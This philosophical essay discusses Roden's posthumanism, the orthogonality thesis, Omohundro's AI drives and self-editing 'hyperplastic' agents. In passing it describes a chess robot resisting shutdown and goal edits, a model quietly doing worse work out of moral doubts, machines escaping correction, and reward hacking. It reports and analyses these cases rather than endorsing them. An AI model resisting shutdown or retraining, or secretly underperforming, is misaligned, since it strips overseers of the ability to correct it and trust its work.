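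Boole can be excused because he had no idea where his work would lead. Someone deliberately trying to make a posthuman knows what the work is for, and Roden himself says that some posthumans might bring about "a very rapid extinction" of humans. The purpose of such a project is therefore enough to identify it as a risk. A version of the principle between the two he considers, applying only to irreversible catastrophes, would permit most technology but could still forbid a gamble with the survival of humanity. And if people need a feasible precursor to recognise the danger, they can stop once they have one.

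In 2011 Roden had drawn a much stronger conclusion. He wrote that anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumans involves "an uninformed rejection" of their value. Precaution could justify that rejection, he argued, only if people knew the worst possible outcome, and speculative posthumanism implies that they can't. He concluded that speculative posthumanism implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". But committing to engineering posthumans would be just as uninformed as rejecting them, and people can know that extinction would be bad enough to justify precaution without knowing the worst possible outcome.

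The chapter leaves out the affirmative ethic and the claim about worst cases. If the search for posthumans is compatible with precaution, that shows at most that the search is permissible, not that it is required. Even that permission is too broad if it covers irreversible attempts. The argument supports research that could reveal a precursor while people can still stop, and perhaps small disconnections whose failure would leave everyone else free to refuse another.

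### Technology that nobody controls

*Posthuman Life* raises another difficulty for precaution, that nobody may be able to apply it. Roden (2014) titled its seventh chapter "New Substantivism". Substantivists, the best known of whom is the French thinker Jacques Ellul, regard technology as a system with its own character, which people cannot simply use as they please.

The chapter describes technology as self-augmenting, because techniques have "a multiplicative effect on the development of other techniques", sometimes in separate fields. Faster computers, for example, make it easier to analyse genes. Since progress comes from many small causes in unexpected places, nobody can foresee where it will go or direct the whole of it. Roden also thinks that technology has no direction of its own and that its growth serves no purpose. In 2018 he denied that it is "an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal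 principles of efficiency".

Raus, who found this the most thought-provoking chapter, suggests that people may have to adjust their view of the world to technology, because they cannot adapt technology to their morals. Raus sees only one alternative, halting technological progress altogether, which would be unrealistic and probably undesirable. Raus's suggestion goes further than the theory warrants. Nobody controls the chemical industry as a whole, but governments have still phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If technology were beyond all control, that would also count against Roden's own proposal, since creating posthumans in order to judge them is an attempt to influence where technology goes.

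The eighth chapter, "The Ethics of Becoming Posthuman", presents disconnection as an opportunity as well as a danger, because it might allow people to explore as yet unknown "morally considerable states of being". Raus finds this optimism somewhat surprising after the earlier chapters' concerns, including the possibility that posthumans could not belong to any human moral community. The unknown states might as easily include new ways to suffer as wonderful ways to live.

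In *The King of Weird Futures*, Rick Searle wants people to guard against this. Searle thinks humanity has made moral progress and should use what it has learned. He compares Roden to a parent who ignores the lessons of a difficult youth. Searle also thinks that any posthumans people create should suffer less than people do. He particularly fears posthumans produced by military or corporate competition, where the most money goes. He does not see what guidance Roden offers on dangers that could end both human and posthuman life.

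Roden's argument rests on our ignorance of what posthumans would be like, so Searle is wrong to suggest that Roden derives a freedom to create any kind of posthuman from the absence of a human essence. But the rule about suffering is useful, because people could apply it to a prototype without a complete theory of posthuman welfare, as long as they could tell whether the prototype suffered.

In 2011 Roden preferred becoming posthuman to watching from outside, because those who became posthuman might be able to shape what posthuman life was like. It might also seem a better way to judge that life, because the judges would live it. However, they might lose the standards by which they had meant to judge it. By 2018 Roden himself was raising a version of this problem. He wrote that people "cannot deliberate on becoming posthuman without pre-empting our deliberation", because the change would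 affect who had a right to take part in the decision. He still held that people can evaluate posthumans only by bringing them about. In the chapter he had offered this as the way to resolve the impasse, but now he called it "the ethical impasse of the posthuman".

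## How far machine values could diverge from human ones

Disconnection is about what a being depends on, which is a separate matter from what it wants. A machine could be dependent or independent, with humanlike values or alien ones, in any combination:

| | Humanlike values | Alien values |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependent on the Wide Human** | An uploaded person running on a hospital's computers | A system in a company's data centre with aims that nobody gave it |
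| **Independent of it** | A self-sufficient colony of uploaded people | The trading agents of Economics 2.0, if they no longer needed human industry |

The system in the data centre is not posthuman, but it could do a great deal of harm before anyone switched it off. Unintended conduct can also come from human-like values. For example, a model with moral doubts about a project might do worse work on it without telling anyone. Its developers would not have intended this, but people have moral doubts about their work too.

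Independence still matters, because it leaves people unable to correct a machine's values. People can retrain a system that runs on their computers, or cut off its electricity. Once the system can run without human support, even a small divergence from human values might last.

### Whether every agent must answer to reasons

If every agent had to resemble humans in some basic way, that would limit how alien a machine's values could be. Bounded posthumanism is the view that humans can know of such a limit in advance. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

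1. All agents satisfy certain conditions on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents, so they can make this inference.
4. Posthumans would be agents, so humans can know that posthumans would satisfy the conditions too.

For Wennemann, the conditions for agency include being able to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms. A posthuman that met these conditions might still want appalling things, as some humans do, but people could ask for its reasons and offer their own. Bounded posthumanism therefore limits the form of agency much more than what an agent might value.

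Roden defends unbounded posthumanism, the view that nobody knows of any such conditions. Posthumans might be sociable and talkative, or they might differ from humans in ways that nobody can picture until some exist. He mainly objects to the second step, asking how an agent could learn from its own case what every other agent must be like.

Phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl thought that people could discover a structure that any experience of a world must have by reflecting on their own experience, such as how time seems to flow into the future. Roden replies that some experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives a person little or no understanding of it. For example, people can see finer differences between colours than they can remember. Time also seems to flow continuously, but nobody can confirm this by attending to shorter and shorter stretches of it. If people cannot tell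 what structure their own experience has, they have no grounds for claiming that every agent's experience must share it.

This is a good reason to distrust limits based on introspection, though it does not show that any agent could do without a human sense of time. It also makes human and machine values harder to compare. Kasper Raus, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a definition on which dark phenomena can influence a person's "dispositions, feelings or actions". If so, people may not fully understand what motivates them, and so may not fully understand the values from which a machine might diverge.

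The American philosopher Robert Brandom relies on social practice instead of introspection. On his account, to have a belief is to take a position in a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which players track what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. A parrot can respond reliably to its surroundings without playing this game, and any thoughts it seems to have are ones that observers attribute to it. Posthumans with thoughts of their own would therefore have to use language and judge one another by public standards.

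Roden uses a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke to object that Brandom cannot explain what makes people follow one rule rather than another. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past answers cannot settle which rule they were following, and their dispositions cannot either, since people can be disposed to make mistakes.

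Brandom tries to solve the problem by appealing to other people's responses. A ticket-taker who opens a door to ticket holders treats them as entitled to enter. But opening the door also fits a rule that admits only ticket holders born within five miles. The problem would disappear if the ticket-taker could already judge who was entitled to enter, but then Brandom would be assuming the kind of thought he wanted to explain.

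Roden thinks the most plausible repair is to say that people follow a rule if a competent interpreter would take them to be following it. This explains one mind by appealing to another, the interpreter's, which it leaves unexplained. Without an account of what it takes to be an interpreter, we cannot use the theory to work out what kinds of agent are possible. Roden makes a similar complaint in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* about the philosopher Ray Brassier, who also explains subjectivity through rules.

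Divine Curation's blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) replies on Brandom's behalf. Dispositions and sanctions never narrow the possible rules down to one, but each narrows them further, and perhaps at some point the rule is definite enough for talk of beliefs to make sense. Judges work similarly. The law leaves them some freedom of interpretation, but each must find a reading that fits earlier decisions, and this makes the law more definite. This is a reasonable defence of Brandom's account of human thought. It gives less support to bounded posthumanism, because there may be other ways to produce agents even if such practices can do so.

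Other philosophers also connect agency to reasons while giving up most of the traditional picture of humanity. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, defines the human "solely in terms of its ability to enter the space of reasons", where people can work out and revise what they ought to be. Wolfendale (2018), in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, wants to free rationality from the human animal, and cites Roden in a footnote for an alternative critique of transhumanist hubris.

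Wolfendale also accepts a demand much like the one Roden makes of Brandom, that a history of reason must show how reason could develop from abilities that other living things share. Wolfendale starts with drives as simple as the one that steers a plant's roots towards water. A successful history would answer the charge that such theories presuppose the minds they are meant to explain. But it would cover one kind of agent, and there might be others.

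### Intelligence and final goals

People who worry about AI often start from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence can have nearly any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. The standard example is a machine that is far cleverer than any human and wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit*, Moynihan (2019) traces such fears to a mistake about intelligence. Bostrom treats intelligence as instrumental reasoning, the ability to find effective ways to reach a goal. Negarestani holds that intelligence involves being answerable for whether one is right, and that having a mind takes more than surviving or collecting rewards. A being intelligent in this sense could presumably question whether paperclips were worth making.

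This disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence." Bostrom could accept Negarestani's definition of the word and call the paperclip machine "competent" instead, and the machine would be just as dangerous. To rule out the danger, Negarestani would have to show that nothing could become very good at planning without also becoming open to reasons about its goals. A definition cannot establish that, because it is a claim about how minds work.

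Roden's unbounded posthumanism goes further than orthogonality by allowing that there might be agents that people could not describe in terms of goals and beliefs at all. The paperclip machine's goal is absurd, but anyone can understand it and use it to make sense of what the machine does.

Goals also make a machine partly predictable, even when they are very strange. In the abstract of a paper on his website, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes rational systems as subject to "drives", including self-protection, resource acquisition, self-improvement and goal preservation. He illustrates the danger with a chess robot. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then win no more games, and a similar reason to refuse an edit that would make it prefer draughts. Goal preservation therefore gives people some idea of what to expect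 from an alien machine, but only if the machine can tell which edits would change its goals.

### An agent that can edit itself

Roden's hyperplastic agent might be unable to tell how far its values had diverged from human ones. Such an agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its power to make more changes. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), Roden gives the example of someone who has unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them, while a hyperplastic agent could find the connection in its brain, or whatever served as one, and break it. He says the idea came from Omohundro's essay *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

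The argument depends on Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, the theory that every mental event is also a physical event but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin was murdered. Seeing the blood causes the belief, so for Davidson some strict law covers the two events. But the law would describe them as states of a physical system, without mentioning beliefs. When we say what Helen believes, we try to make the best sense of her as a whole, so we may have to revise our account as we learn more about her other beliefs. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this standard.

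Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent has an "Agenda", a set of things it wants its edits to achieve, such as keeping itself alive and hyperplastic. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Each of the agent's mental states is also a physical state, so the agent can change what it believes or wants by changing itself physically.
2. Because no laws connect the physical with the mental, the agent cannot reliably infer what it will believe or want after an edit.
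3. Experience of past edits is little help, because what held for the agent's old design may not hold for its new one.
4. The agent therefore cannot express its Agenda in terms of beliefs and desires. It has to aim at states that it can infer from physical facts.
5. Others cannot use beliefs and desires to predict the agent either. We expect people to keep a belief until they find evidence against it, but an edit could remove any of the agent's beliefs, whatever the evidence.

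Roden concludes that humans could not interpret hyperplastic agents by working out what they believe and want, and that the agents would need "an entirely different idiom" to understand themselves and one another.

Roden does not apply this argument to goal preservation in the paper, although he published a magazine article in 2013 subtitled "Smearing Omohundro's Basic AI Drives". One can infer that a hyperplastic agent might want to keep its goals without knowing which edits would preserve them. Its drive to improve itself would then conflict with its drive to preserve those goals. It could stop editing itself, or continue and accept that its goals might drift.

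There may be a way around this, though this is also an inference and not Roden's own claim. Davidson's theory rules out predicting mental facts from physical ones, but it doesn't rule out predicting physical facts from other physical facts. An agent that wanted paperclips could use a good enough physical model to predict whether its edited self would keep bending wire into a certain shape, without mentioning desires. An agent that wanted to treat people fairly would find this harder, because it could not easily define fairness in physical terms. If this is right, crude goals might survive repeated self-editing better than the values people would most like a machine to keep.

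### Objections to the hyperplastic argument

Roden acknowledges that philosophers dispute Davidson's theory. Some think physics could explain psychology without laws that match mental states to physical ones. Others might reply that no scientific theory is as self-contained as Davidson thinks physics is, so psychology is not a special case. Roden assumes for the sake of argument that Davidson is right, or that someone can repair his theory.

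Even if Davidson is right, the absence of strict laws does not rule out reliable predictions. Anaesthetists have no exceptionless law connecting a drug with unconsciousness, but they can still put patients to sleep. Roden answers that such regularities hold only for beings whose basic design stays much the same. That is a fair point about an agent that constantly rebuilds all of itself, but an agent that can change any part of itself need not change every part at once. It could make small edits one at a time and learn what each kind tends to do.

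An engineer might also store the agent's goals explicitly, in a file that the agent leaves alone when it edits everything else. This would work well for a goal such as winning at chess, but less well for an instruction to protect patients. An edit elsewhere could change what the agent counted as a patient, and so change how it acted on the instruction, even if the file stayed the same.

The agent could also try each edit on a copy of itself and adopt it only if the copy behaves well. This seems the most practical answer to Roden, since it requires no laws connecting the physical and the mental. It does not provide certainty, because the copy's behaviour during a trial would fit more than one account of its goals, just as a list of sums below 57 fits more than one rule. But longer and more varied trials would rule out many alternatives, and an agent might reasonably settle for a low risk of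 error.

In 2018 Roden made only modest claims for the argument. He called hyperplasticity "an ideal limit", said that a significant degree of it might be impossible in worlds like ours, and described his purpose as "salutary not demonstrative". He wanted to show that human ideas of agency might be too parochial to apply to very different beings. The argument supports that warning, but not the stronger claim that there could actually be agents humans cannot interpret.

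The 2015 paper's conclusion appears to contradict the 2012 chapter, where Roden found no grounds for thinking that any posthuman would be uninterpretable in principle. The two are compatible if the 2015 paper rules out only interpretation in our present psychological vocabulary. Roden says in that paper that humans could not understand hyperplastic agents without abandoning the concepts they now use to understand themselves. Someone who learned the agents' own idiom might still understand them.

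A physical model might predict everything a hyperplastic agent would do without showing whether anything mattered to it, so the model would not be enough to judge whether the agent's life was good or bad. If "wanting" did not apply to the agent, it would make little sense to ask how far its values had diverged from ours.

### How close present systems come

Present language models are a long way from being hyperplastic. Their abilities and tendencies depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust by training. Neither the developers nor the model can find and delete beliefs at will, and a model normally does not change its weights while it is working. Some experimental coding agents rewrite the software around the model, such as its instructions and tools, and keep the versions that score better on tests. This resembles testing edits on copies, although the weights usually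 stay the same. AI also helps people develop new models, but that is different from a model editing itself.

Developers nevertheless face a mild version of the problem Roden describes. They can look up every weight in a model and calculate how a training step changes it, but they usually cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave in a new situation, so they have to test it. Tests of a model's values record what it says and does in a limited range of situations, which leaves some doubt about what it would do in others. This problem exists whether or not Davidson is right, though better methods of interpreting a model's internal workings might reduce it.

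It is also debatable whether such systems have values of their own. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that simulated agents lack the inner motivation of living agents. In living things, according to Kiefer, thinking is inseparable from the physical processes of the body, and this is essential to desire and value. Kiefer thinks this lack of motivation predicts problems like reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. If Kiefer is right, a machine could behave in ways its designers never wanted without having alien values, or any values at all.
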